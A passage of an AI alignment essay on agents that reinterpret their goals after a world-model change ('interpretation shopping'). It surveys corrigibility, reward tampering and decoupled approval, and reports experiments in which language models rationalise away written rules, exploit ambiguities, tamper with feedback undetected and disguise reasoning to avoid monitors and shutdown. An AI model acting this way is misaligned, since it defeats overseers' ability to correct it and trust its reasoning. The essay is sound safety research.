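Medical researchers face a similar temptation when a trial measures many outcomes and they can decide afterwards which one shows whether the drug worked. Preregistration requires them to name the main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large cardiovascular disease treatment trials funded by a US government institute. A significant benefit on the main outcome was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8%), when registration had become normal.

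They found that registration was strongly associated with the shift towards null results. The study was observational, and other things changed over the same period. Ordinary care for heart disease improved, for example, which left new drugs less room to help. But the size of the drop suggests that freedom to choose the outcome afterwards had mattered a great deal.

An ontological crisis differs from a trial in three ways. A public registry records a trial's plan where the researchers can't quietly rewrite it, whereas an agent may be able to edit its own rule. The terms of a trial's plan also keep their meaning, since "death" means the same thing at the end as at the start, while the terms of an agent's goal may not carry over to the new model. And researchers who name an outcome in advance usually don't know which one will favour the drug, but a capable agent might predict, well before it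 adopts the new model, which scoring rule will favour an easy reading. This is a reason for the designers to fix the rule themselves, and early.

### Unforeseen models and later corrections

Choosing a translation in advance works only for models that the designers' family of models or their rule covers. Someone who has stored translations for corridors of up to twenty cells has none for a corridor with a side door. De Blanc's score could still handle the door, but not a new sensor. When a model falls outside both the family and the rule, the agent must stop, improvise or ask someone. If it improvises, it chooses a reading when it can already see which values are attainable, which the commitment was supposed to prevent.

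The other main limit comes from asking someone. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle much of it rigorously in advance. If the operators can amend the translation rule, the agent can influence the reading by influencing them. For instance, the diamond maker might show them only the evidence that makes silicon look like a kind of carbon.

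Refusing all amendments would remove this opening, but it would also make the designers' mistakes permanent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the same property makes a realistic agent keep its rule and resist correction. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for manipulation would help, because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways to influence people that the penalties don't cover.

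Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to make an agent accept corrections without giving it a reason to seek or prevent them. The agent can refuse any update at no cost, but its reward doesn't depend on what the update would do to its goal:

```
reward for action a, refusing updates   =  Q(a, refuse)
reward for action a, accepting updates  =  Q(a, refuse) + δ
```

Q(a, refuse) is the long-run value the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes action a and refuses any update sent during that action. The bonus δ is a small positive number. The agent chooses each action only for its immediate reward, although Q is a long-run value.

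Suppose the diamond maker can make 100 blocks if it keeps its present reading, and disabling the operators' update channel would leave it time to make only 99. Continuing to work and accepting updates earns 100 + δ, while disabling the channel first earns at most 99 + δ. It therefore leaves the channel open, even if it expects the operators to impose the harder carbon-12 reading. Persuading them to adopt the silicon reading would take effort and earn nothing extra, because Q is calculated as if the agent refused the update.

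Hudson tested the method in simulated grids, where standard training produced agents that resisted updates and the transformed goal produced agents that accepted them. In a test with language models, adding the idea to the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. The method gives an agent no reason to leave updates possible if it loses nothing by blocking them, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that an agent would lose at least slightly by disrupting the update channel.

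The process remains riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because the agent's actions can still change what the operators decide. Hudson's method removes the agent's incentive to exploit this, but it doesn't stop the operators themselves from interpretation shopping. If silicon is cheap and diamond is expensive, they may be tempted to decide that silicon was close enough.

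## Separating the part that interprets from the part that optimises

A rule fixed in advance still has to run inside the agent. If one program both translates the goal and plans how to achieve it, its estimates of attainable value are close at hand while it translates, and a bug or a later change to the program could let them affect the result. Designers can reduce this risk by splitting the agent into an interpreter and a planner, with information flowing only from the interpreter to the planner:

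```
interpreter:   O₀, O₁, U                           →   φ
planner:       O₁, U∘φ, present state, resources   →   actions
```

The interpreter receives the old model, the new model and the goal, but not the planner's estimates of attainable value, the agent's present state or its resources. The planner receives a finished reading and can't request a different one. This design for ontological crises is an inference from research on agents that learn their world models and research on agents that might tamper with their own rewards.

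Withholding the planner's estimates doesn't by itself stop the interpreter from favouring readings that are easier to satisfy. In de Blanc's corridor, an interpreter without the agent's starting position can't compute which end is easier to reach. But it can compute that standing in either of the last two cells is never harder than standing in the last one, so it could favour the merged reading even without the planner's estimates. The interpreter still needs a value-blind rule. Separation keeps out the planner's much better estimates and gives designers a smaller program to check.

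### Learning a model before giving the goal a meaning

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed defining an agent's utility over its model of the environment, which the agent has to learn before its goal refers to anything. He wanted to prevent self-delusion, in which an agent uses a "delusion box" to replace its own observations with more pleasing ones, for example by hanging pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

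Up to some time step M, a training utility function rewards the agent only for learning. It looks for the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, with shorter programs favoured in advance:

```
λ(h)  =  the q that maximises  P(h | q) · 2^(−length of q)
```

An algorithm then searches this model for a variable that fits a specification the designers wrote, and binds the utility function to that variable. The agent starts to pursue its goal only after this binding.

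In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables and the agent sees two of them. The agent earns 1 whenever a certain action matches "the environment variable that is not observed". At the start this phrase refers to nothing, because the agent has no model. The agent's observations then usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two yes-or-no variables have only four possible states, too few to track this cycle, so the model needs a third variable. Hibbard searched 1,458 simple candidates and found only one set of rules that fits. The phrase refers to the third variable in those rules.

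If the specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. The diamond maker's "type-6 object" would match nothing after the move to nuclear physics, and stopping would be safer than improvising. Hibbard mentions that several variables might match, but gives no rule for choosing among them. He expects designers of real agents to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work.

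Hibbard's second example shows how interpretation shopping, which he doesn't discuss, could undo his design. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches "the environment variable that is observed". This phrase is meant to refer to a variable behind the sensor, which the agent can predict on three steps out of four. By guessing on the fourth, it earns 0.875 on average. But the phrase could also loosely mean the sensor reading itself. With the delusion box, the agent can make that reading match its previous action every time and earn 1. An agent that shopped for interpretations would choose the second meaning and then use the box. Hibbard leaves the matching algorithm open, so it is up to the designers to keep these average rewards out of it.

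Interpreting the goal before optimising for it is harder once the agent is acting. Hibbard wants the agent to keep learning, and accepts that the binding between its goal and its model may change as the model improves. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), he warns that an agent maximising its present utility function may try to remove the updates to that function. He therefore uses two agents, one that learns a model and never acts, and another that acts. The interpreter is a fixed procedure between them that extracts human values from the model.

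The learner needs a record of what actions do, so many surrogate agents act in its place. Each talks to only one person, so that none can build a model of society as a whole. Hibbard proves that the learner reports its model accurately and does nothing else. The learner chooses the model that best explains a history that has already ended, so nothing that happens after the report can improve its score.

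### Which arrows must be absent

A causal influence diagram makes this kind of separation easier to check. Its nodes represent an agent's decisions, its utility and other relevant variables, and its arrows show what can affect what. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to find when an agent has an incentive to interfere with its own reward. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, similarly, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path passes through it. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive, but the agent may lack the incentive even when a path exists.

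For the separated agent, the main arrows are:

```
evidence → O₁ → φ → U∘φ → utility ← outcome ← action
```

The planner also sees O₁ and U∘φ when it chooses an action. Four further arrows would defeat the design:

| Arrow that must be absent | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Action → φ | The planner rewrites the translation |
| Action → evidence | The planner chooses what the interpreter learns |
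| Attainable value → φ | The interpreter shops |
| φ → outcome, other than through the planner's actions | The planner gains by changing the reading for its side effects |

The last row adapts an assumption Everitt and colleagues call privacy. If other people can see an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Similarly, a diamond maker might prefer the reading that makes its operators give it more energy.

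Their criterion covers only paths that begin with the agent's actions, so it doesn't detect the arrow from attainable value to φ and would miss the shopping rule based on the agent's starting cell. Designers have to check for this arrow separately.

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid to illustrate tampering. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially favours rocks. Stepping on the user's square corrects it, and stepping on two other squares switches the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1, which makes its goal easier to satisfy, and collects everything.

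One remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its present reward function. One version of this agent protects that function, like the "realistic" agents described earlier. In the grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks. A second version plans as if its present reward function will never change. It neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it collects diamonds after the user corrects its reward. In the separated agent, an optimiser of the first kind might block the interpreter from sending a new reading, but one of the second kind would have no reason to.

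Everitt and colleagues also give a small example of a change in representation. Suppose an agent's reward depends on its beliefs, and its predictive model records 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1). A replacement model records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function still treats the first number as the confidence in state 1, it now rewards the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that plans around such changes may try to keep its old model, or to update the reward function along with the model. Updating the reward function requires a translation between the two models, which here only has to swap two numbers. They don't say how to find a translation when the models differ more deeply.

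### Removing an incentive when the arrow remains

An agent has to act in the world to learn about it, so designers can't always stop its actions from affecting the evidence it learns from. They can instead try to remove its incentive to exploit that influence. Two methods do this for rewards and feedback, but neither deals with changes of world model.

The first comes from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. Their agent scores each action as if the delicate part would turn out the way it would have after some default action, so it gets no credit for results it achieves through the delicate part.

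In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as fixed, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

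Designers could treat the choice of φ as delicate in the same way. The diamond maker that refused a free measurement would then score the plans with and without the measurement as if its current interpretation of its goal would not change. It would have no reason either to avoid the measurement or to make it, so the designers would have to schedule it.

An agent with no incentive to influence something can still influence it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated an article recommender, treating users' preferences as delicate. Their method slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences drifted even under random recommendations, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Similarly, a diamond maker with no incentive to influence the interpreter might still destroy the only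 sample that could have settled a question about isotopes.

Path-specific effects are also difficult to calculate. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't establish them over more than one time step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. After an ontological crisis, the obvious simulator is the new model, which the agent has only just adopted.

The second method is decoupled approval, from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). At each step the agent takes one action and asks its supervisor about another, which it draws separately from the same policy. It learns only from the supervisor's answer. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, the corruption affects the score of the separately drawn action, so on average the agent doesn't learn to repeat the tampering.

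Decoupling was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's feedback, so the agent can corrupt the feedback by moving the blocks. The table gives results for two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients, with and without decoupling.

| How the agent learns | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
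|---|---|---|
| From reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| From approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| From decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| From approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| From decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| From reward it can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval. The agents maximised approval one step at a time, so they had no reason to seek out future chances to tamper. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. But the approval was unusually good, because Uesato and colleagues computed it with a network trained on the true rewards.

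The proof assumes that tampering raises the feedback equally for every action the agent might ask about, so it fails if an action improves only its own score. A similar problem would arise in translation if a diamond maker showed its supervisors a demonstration in which silicon looks like carbon. This would raise approval for the silicon reading in particular, so asking about readings at random wouldn't help.

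### Choosing beliefs without wishful thinking

*The role of goals in belief selection* (Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues, 2009), a paper on belief revision, contains an argument against complete separation. It accepts that goals shouldn't determine which sets of beliefs are candidates, but would let goals choose between candidates that the evidence supports equally.

Boella and colleagues give the example of a politician who wants to be re-elected. He believes that a liberal policy and public spending each reduce unemployment, and that lower unemployment wins elections. A trusted source then tells him that a liberal policy won't get him re-elected. He must give up either the belief that a liberal policy reduces unemployment or the belief that lower unemployment wins elections. Keeping the first because he would like it to be true is wishful thinking. Boella and colleagues argue that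 he should keep the second. If it is true, he can win by increasing public spending, and if it is false, he would have lost anyway.

They then define wishful thinking formally as choosing the beliefs with the best possible outcome. For the politician, this definition selects the belief about elections, which they had defended as rational. A cautious rule, which looks at the worst outcome instead, selects the liberal policy in their calculation. So their formal definitions separate good from bad uses of goals less clearly than their informal argument does.

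Comparing each choice across all the possible facts is still useful for translation. The table does this for the diamond maker, assuming there is a fact about what its designers meant by "carbon". Each row shows what the agent would achieve by adopting one reading, judged by each possible meaning.

| Reading adopted | Designers meant six protons | Designers meant six protons, six neutrons | Designers meant fourteen protons |
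|---|---|---|---|
| Six protons, any neutrons | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Six protons, six neutrons | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Fourteen protons | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

A shopper compares only the diagonal entries, where each reading is scored by its own standard, and picks silicon. Suppose instead that the mismatch score has ruled out silicon but doesn't separate the other two readings. The cautious rule then picks carbon-12, because pure carbon-12 diamond counts under both. This rule chooses the harder reading, even though it uses information about what the agent can achieve.

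The separated design can get the same benefit without giving the interpreter any of these numbers if the interpreter sends the planner a weighted mixture of both readings, as in the measurement example. But the interpreter has to exclude bad readings completely. If the silicon reading kept a weight of only 10%, making silicon crystal would be worth 100, while no diamond plan could be worth more than 90. The agent would make silicon even though the interpreter had assigned that reading a low probability.

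### How attainable value can get back in

The interpreter and the planner will probably share a world model, because learning two would take much more training. If the planner's training also adjusts that model, it can change the information available to the interpreter. For example, the model might come to represent carbon and silicon identically because the planner's top-ranked plan treats them alike, and then no translation of the goal could distinguish them. Designers can avoid this by training the model only to predict, as Hibbard does, and giving the interpreter a frozen copy. Everitt and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that this training encourages the model to represent only what future observations could reveal.

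Even with a frozen copy, the planner may find states that φ translates wrongly and steer towards them. Everitt and colleagues describe the same risk for rewards based on an agent's beliefs. They note that if the agent doesn't alter its predictive model, the relationship between its beliefs and the world stays stable, so a reward function could in principle learn to interpret those beliefs correctly. The errors can then be corrected, but someone still has to find them before the planner exploits them.

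Training can also make an interpreter favour readings with high attainable value, even if it never receives that value as an input. If designers train the interpreter to increase the whole agent's reward, it will drift towards easy readings. Selection has the same effect. In the recommendation experiment, the simulation regularly replaced the least successful systems with copies of the most successful, which gave the systems an incentive to make users more predictable. Similarly, a company that trained ten diamond makers and kept the most productive would tend to keep one that had settled on silicon. Designers can avoid this by training and selecting interpreters on their mismatch scores alone.

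Penalising an agent when designers catch it choosing a reading because it is easy to satisfy is less reliable than separating interpretation from optimisation. Uesato and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty whenever a detector flagged tampering. The detector had caught every case in an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

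The planner can also influence the interpreter by choosing its data. Hibbard's surrogate agents prevent this while the first model is being learned, but he then has the acting agent periodically relearn the model from its own history, so its actions determine the data used for the next interpretation. A separate experimenter could instead collect the data on a schedule that the planner can't change, which would move the design closer to uninfluenceable learning. The planner could still affect the results by accident, so the samples and instruments would also need protection.

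Finally, the way the interpreter is scored might give it an incentive to influence what the planner does. Hibbard's proof about his learner depends on scoring it against a history that has already ended. Suppose designers instead scored an interpreter by how well its translation predicted events after the planner had acted on it. The interpreter could then score well by choosing a goal that led the planner to make the world simpler, such as by filling it with identical silicon crystals. Scoring the interpreter only on data from before the planner acts removes this incentive.

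The proof also assumes that the learner does nothing except maximise its stated score. A short, hand-written search such as de Blanc's hill climbing can do little else, but it works only for small models. An interpreter for larger models would probably be a trained network, and its training score doesn't determine what it will do. Uesato and colleagues found that leaving one correction out of decoupled Q-learning raised tampering from 12% to 19%, even though the agent's feedback came from the same source in both cases.

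## What happens when one trained network both reads the rules and seeks reward

In most language models, the same trained network interprets the instructions and decides what to do. Reinforcement learning adjusts the whole network to increase reward. If training rewards something the instructions forbid, the network may learn to interpret the instructions as permitting it.

The experiments below used written rules whose words kept their ordinary meaning, so no goal had to be translated into a new world model. The results are therefore evidence only by analogy about agents that don't separate interpreting a goal from optimising for it. The rules correspond to the old goal, and whatever training rewarded corresponds roughly to attainable value. The match is rough because the reward came from past training, whereas an agent that picks the reading easiest to satisfy looks ahead to what each one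 would let it achieve.

### Reward first, rules afterwards

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model, separately in five settings. They told the model to write out its reasoning before each answer. One setting rewarded compliance with harmful requests. Each of the other four rewarded a preference for safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs or larger delayed payoffs.

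They then tested each model on new questions. The prompt included a constitution, a list of principles for the model to follow, that opposed its training. For example, a model rewarded for choosing immediate payoffs now had to apply principles that favoured long-term benefit.

The models followed the constitution less the longer they were trained. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated their reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Motivated reasoning argues for a conclusion the reasoner already wants by stressing the points in its favour and playing down the rest. In all five settings, the judge found more motivated reasoning as compliance fell. In one case, a model chose the immediate payoff and played down a principle about creating value by saying of the later reward, "I may not even need it in a year".

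The safe and risky settings are the most useful for the analogy. The model trained to prefer safe options explained away a constitution that favored risk, and the model trained to prefer risky options did the same with one that favored caution. A general bias towards caution or risk can't explain both results. However, Howe and Carroll changed the constitution along with the reward, and a test for value-blindness would change only the reward.

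To check the judge, one of the two researchers rated 50 examples from a late round of training in one setting. The ratings matched the judge's exactly in 27 cases and came within one point in 46. Howe and Carroll also split the scale into two categories and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on where they split the scale. This is good agreement, but the only rater was involved in the study. They also ran each experiment only once, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

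Motivated reasoning can also mislead a weaker model that checks for violations, so reading a model's reasoning is not a complete safeguard.

### Rules first, then reward for breaking them

Howe and Carroll gave their models the constitution only after training, so the models had never learned to follow it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, instead began by training gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model rarely showed the last two preferences, so those two rules made it easy to check whether the training had worked. The trained models almost always chose the favoured cheese and the American company, which showed that it had.

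Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded these models for breaking the rule against harm. They gave the models harmful requests both in plain form and rewritten as mathematics problems. They rewarded full answers to the rewritten requests and penalised answers to the plain ones. For comparison, they trained the original model in the same way, and they tested all the models on new requests.

| | Original model | Models trained on a constitution |
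|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to rewritten requests after 60 training steps | 82% | 60% |
| Harmful answers to rewritten requests after 120 steps | 92% | 85–91% |
| Harmful answers preceded by reasoning that the rules don't apply | 34% | 92% |
| Harmful answers where the reasoning calls the request harmful or asks whether to answer | 24% | 86% |
| Share of those answers where the reasoning narrows the rule to exclude the request | 25% | 72% |

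The constitution slowed training but hardly changed the final result. It had a much larger effect on the models' reasoning. Models trained on a constitution would argue, for instance, that a request fell outside the rule because it involved a crime but no violence. The original model often solved the problem without justifying its answer.

A model trained on a constitution mentions rules more often, which gives it more chances to argue that it needn't follow them. The last row of the table partly corrects for this by counting only answers where the reasoning had raised the issue, and the gap is still large.

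The constitution already covered the disguise by stating that a harmful request stays harmful "however it is phrased or presented". Even a precisely worded rule, fixed in advance, does little if the network that applies it is also rewarded for getting around it.

Several further tests help to identify the cause:

- Khursheed and colleagues replaced the rewritten harmful requests with harmless ones and kept the rest of the training the same. Harmful answers then rose only to about 8%, the original model's rate before any of this training. The reward for harmful answers was therefore responsible for most of the increase.
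- They removed the rule against harm from one constitution. The resulting model gave harmful answers 59% of the time after 60 steps, about the same as the models that had the rule. So the slower learning didn't come from that rule in particular.
- They put the constitution back in the prompt after 60 steps. This reduced harmful answers in all 12 training runs they tested, but most of the effect of the training remained. Forgetting the rules can't be the whole explanation.

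In another experiment, they trained the original model to answer harmful requests only when the user claimed to be a grader who gave low scores to partial answers. By the end of training, 94% of its harmful answers followed reasoning that gave the grader or the grader's wishes as a reason to answer. The model openly used the prospect of a good score as a reason to comply, which is different from using it to choose what a rule means.

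### Whether explaining the rules helps

If a model has learned why a rule exists, it may be less likely to accept a convenient reading that defeats the rule's purpose. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing rules alone with the same rules accompanied by the values behind them. Khursheed and colleagues report that the explanations reduced "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify breaking them, but don't say by how much.

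Their own experiment found little benefit. One version of their constitution gave no reason for the rules, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. After the opposing training, the three groups of models argued about equally often, and in similar ways, that the harm rule didn't apply.

These findings may be compatible. Li and colleagues measured reinterpretation on a fixed set of tests, while Khursheed and colleagues measured it after rewarding models for breaking the rules. An explanation could make a model less likely to reinterpret rules but fail to prevent reinterpretation that is directly rewarded. The experiments don't establish this, because they also used different constitutions and training procedures. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the constitution. Loyalty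 to America is also an indirect reason to avoid harm, and a more direct reason might have been harder to argue away.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit from teaching reasons in a different setting. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant turning down unethical ways to reach its goal. Examples that mostly showed the right action reduced misaligned behaviour in similar tests from 22% to 15%, while examples with more reasoning about ethics and values reduced it to about 3%. But the researchers measured what the model did, not how it interpreted rules, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards it.

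### Whether this is interpretation shopping

Neither Howe and Carroll nor Khursheed and colleagues observed a model that, before choosing an action, compared how easily it could satisfy each reading. Their models may have chosen an action first and then found a reading to justify it.

Language models sometimes decide before they reason. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to use a software tool. They could usually predict a model's decision from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. They then altered that activity to push the model towards the opposite decision. In one test, this made Qwen3-4B use tools it had previously declined. Two judges agreed on how to classify 58 of these cases, and in 53 of them the model had invented support for its new choice.

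In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only tool available controlled the volume. The unaltered model said it couldn't play the song. The altered model, which researchers had pushed towards using a tool, still recognised that the user wanted to hear the song. But it set the volume to 100, and weakly justified this in its reasoning by treating the volume control as if it could play music.

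In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions and found a weaker signal of the same kind. They could partly predict whether a model would switch to the hinted answer before it began reasoning. Their predictions scored between 0.65 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Howe and Carroll's main prompt may have encouraged rationalisation, because it asked the model to give its own view before working through the constitution. They point out that the constitution was in the prompt from the start, so the model could take it into account in its first view. When they also tried a stricter prompt that simply told the model to follow the constitution, compliance was higher on average but still declined over training in most settings.

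Rationalisation can't explain all of Khursheed and colleagues' results, because changing the reasoning sometimes changed the answer. They started the model's reasoning either with a sentence about checking the constitution or with one about restating the problem. The outcome differed in 677 of 3,458 comparisons, and in 524 of those the model refused only after the sentence about the constitution.

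Hiding how much value the agent could attain under each reading can prevent the interpreter from choosing the reading that is easiest to satisfy, but it doesn't help if the agent chooses an action first and interprets its goal later. A design that separates the interpreter from the planner would also have to ensure that the planner acts on the reading it receives.

Another possible explanation is that Howe and Carroll's judge overestimated motivated reasoning. It received both the constitution and the reasoning, so it may have given high scores to any argument for breaking the rules, even an honest mistake. Motivated reasoning would then appear to rise whenever compliance fell. The human ratings make this less likely but don't rule it out, since the human rater could have made the same error.

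This is less of a problem for Khursheed and colleagues' comparison, because they applied the same judge to harmful answers from both kinds of model. A judge that was equally lenient or strict with both would not produce a gap of 92% to 34%. A second judge from another company also agreed closely with the first on a sample of 250 answers (kappa 0.88). But both judges could only label the content of the reasoning, which doesn't show whether the reasoning caused the answer.

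Finally, a model may break a rule without reinterpreting it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. They then gave it examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured saving money reduced this to 13%, and the model then followed the charter less often as following it cost more.

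A tester who sees only that the model's choices change with the price can't tell whether it chose its interpretation of the charter to suit the price or understood the charter correctly and gave it less weight. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, another model often discussed the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it, and then chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them. The price test therefore has to examine how the model reads the charter as well as what it does.

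### A more direct test

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, came closer to testing whether a model chooses a reading because it is easy to satisfy. They told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with users, who then asked for "some" of the objects. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave away only one object in 318 of 480 trials, although in a separate test it correctly answered that the user wanted more than one. The model understood the request, but this result doesn't show that its reading would change if the incentives did.

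Choi and colleagues varied the incentives in their second experiment. Suppose a tax rule applies to anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and the client is an unmarried New Yorker who has donated. Whether the rule applies depends on how the reader groups the conditions. They kept the wording and facts the same but swapped the tax rates.

| Reading of the rule | Does it apply? | Tax if the rule sets 30% and the alternative is 10% | Tax if the rule sets 10% and the alternative is 30% |
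|---|---|---|---|
| (Texas and married) or donated | Yes | 30% | 10% |
| Texas and (married or donated) | No | 10% | 30% |

The client pays an average of 20% if the model keeps to either reading, but 10% both times if the model switches readings to suit the client. This comparison is close to the test for value-blindness, because only the payoffs change between the two cases.

Choi and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had usually given away more than one object in the first experiment, exploited this kind of ambiguity more. Models trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek R1 did not exploit the loopholes. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their prompts gave them a goal that conflicted with the user's. The experiment shows that some models, given such a goal, can choose a reading because it serves that goal, but it doesn't show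 that reinforcement learning teaches them to do so.

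## Choices that a value-blind rule leaves open

A value-blind rule keeps attainable value out of the score, but the score may not single out one translation. Two translations may tie, or the search for the lowest score may stop too early. Someone also has to choose the score and the new model. If the agent makes any of these choices based on how easily it could satisfy the resulting goal, it is interpretation shopping again, even though it follows the rule.

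### Two rooms that can swap places

Suppose an agent's world consists of two rooms. The agent can stay where it is or switch to the other room, and its sensor gives the same reading in both. In de Blanc's notation, the model is:

```
T^stay  =  | 1  0 |      T^switch  =  | 0  1 |      A  =  | 1  1 |
           | 0  1 |                   | 1  0 |
```

Swapping the two rooms reverses the order of the rows and columns in each T matrix and the order of the columns in A, but this leaves all three matrices unchanged.

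In the old model, the rooms are labeled north and south, and the agent's goal is to be in the north room. The new model has the same matrices but different labels for the rooms. Two exact translations connect the models. They match the new rooms to north and south in opposite ways, and both have a mismatch score of zero. De Blanc wanted the labels on states to be irrelevant, so his method cannot choose between these two translations. A translation that maps each new room to north or south with equal probability has a worse score, 8 bits.

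The matrices leave out the agent's beliefs about where it is, which may help it choose a translation. The agent could choose the one that best turns its new belief into its old one. This rule is value-blind because it uses neither U nor attainable value. The table shows when the rule works, with the same rewards and discounting as in the corridor.

| Old belief about its room | New belief about its room | Does matching beliefs break the tie? | Attainable value of the two readings |
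|---|---|---|---|
| Even or certain | Even | No | 5 and 5 |
| Certain | Certain | Yes | 9 and 10 |
| Even | Certain | No | 9 and 10 |

For example, if the new model calls the rooms "older" and "newer" and the agent doesn't know which one it is in, its new belief is split evenly between them. Whatever it does, it has a one-half chance of being in the goal room at each step under either reading. The two readings are still tied, but an agent that shops for the easier one gains nothing.

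Suppose the new model calls the rooms "here", meaning the room the agent occupied when it changed models, and "there". The agent is certain that it is "here". If it was certain under the old model that it was in the south room, then "here" must be south, and it has to switch rooms to reach its goal of being in the north room. An agent that picked the easiest reading to satisfy would decide that "here" was north and stay put.

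This rule would fail the earlier blindness test, which changes only the agent's starting position, because "here" would then refer to the other room. That failure would be a false positive, since the same physical room counts as north either way.

In the last row, the agent had lost track of which room was which before it changed models. Its old belief gives no reason to prefer either translation, so an agent looking for the easiest reading to satisfy can choose the one that makes "here" north. An agent that foresaw the change could create this situation by erasing its record of where it was.

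### Breaking the tie

The agent could draw lots between the two readings, mix them, or take the simpler one. Drawing lots is value-blind if the agent has to accept the result. If it can draw up to three times and stop once it gets the easier reading, its chance of getting that reading rises from 50% to 87.5%. Even with a single draw, listing one reading twice under different descriptions raises that reading's chance from 50% to about 67%.

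A mixture gives each reading a weight of one half, so each room is worth 0.5 and the agent has no preference between staying and switching. But the agent is willing to give up some utility to find out more. Suppose it has lost track of the rooms, and someone who knows which one is north offers to tell it in exchange for 1 unit of utility. An agent with a mixture expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 − 1 = 8.5 if it accepts and 5 if it doesn't, so it accepts. An agent that has drawn lots sees no reason to accept, because it already expects 9 or 10 under the reading it drew, even though it can expect only 5 by the original goal.

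Mixtures do worse when one reading is far easier to satisfy than the others. A 10% weight on the silicon reading was enough to make the diamond maker produce silicon. If it instead picked one reading at random, using the weights as probabilities, it would have only a 10% chance of picking the silicon reading.

Simplicity can't decide between the two translations of the rooms, since each pairs two rooms with two others. A rule such as "pair the rooms in the order the models list them" would break the tie, but then the order of the list would decide what the goal means, and an agent that writes its own list could choose that order.

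### Searching for the best translation

Even when one translation has the lowest mismatch score, the agent has to find it. De Blanc's hill climbing ended at several different local optima, and he reported the best of ten runs. For the choice to stay value-blind, "best" has to mean the lowest mismatch score. An agent that ranked the ten results by attainable value would be choosing among them by how well it could satisfy each one, even though a value-blind search had produced them all.

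The agent can also influence the result by deciding when to stop. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of finding the translation with the lowest score and a 30% chance of finding the second-best, which gives an easy reading. Other runs end somewhere worse. If the agent must do ten runs and take the lowest score, it adopts the easy reading about 34% of the time. If it can choose when to stop, it can stop as soon as the easy reading has the lowest score so far, and it then adopts that reading 75% of the time. An agent that picks the starting maps can raise its chances further by starting right beside the translation it wants.

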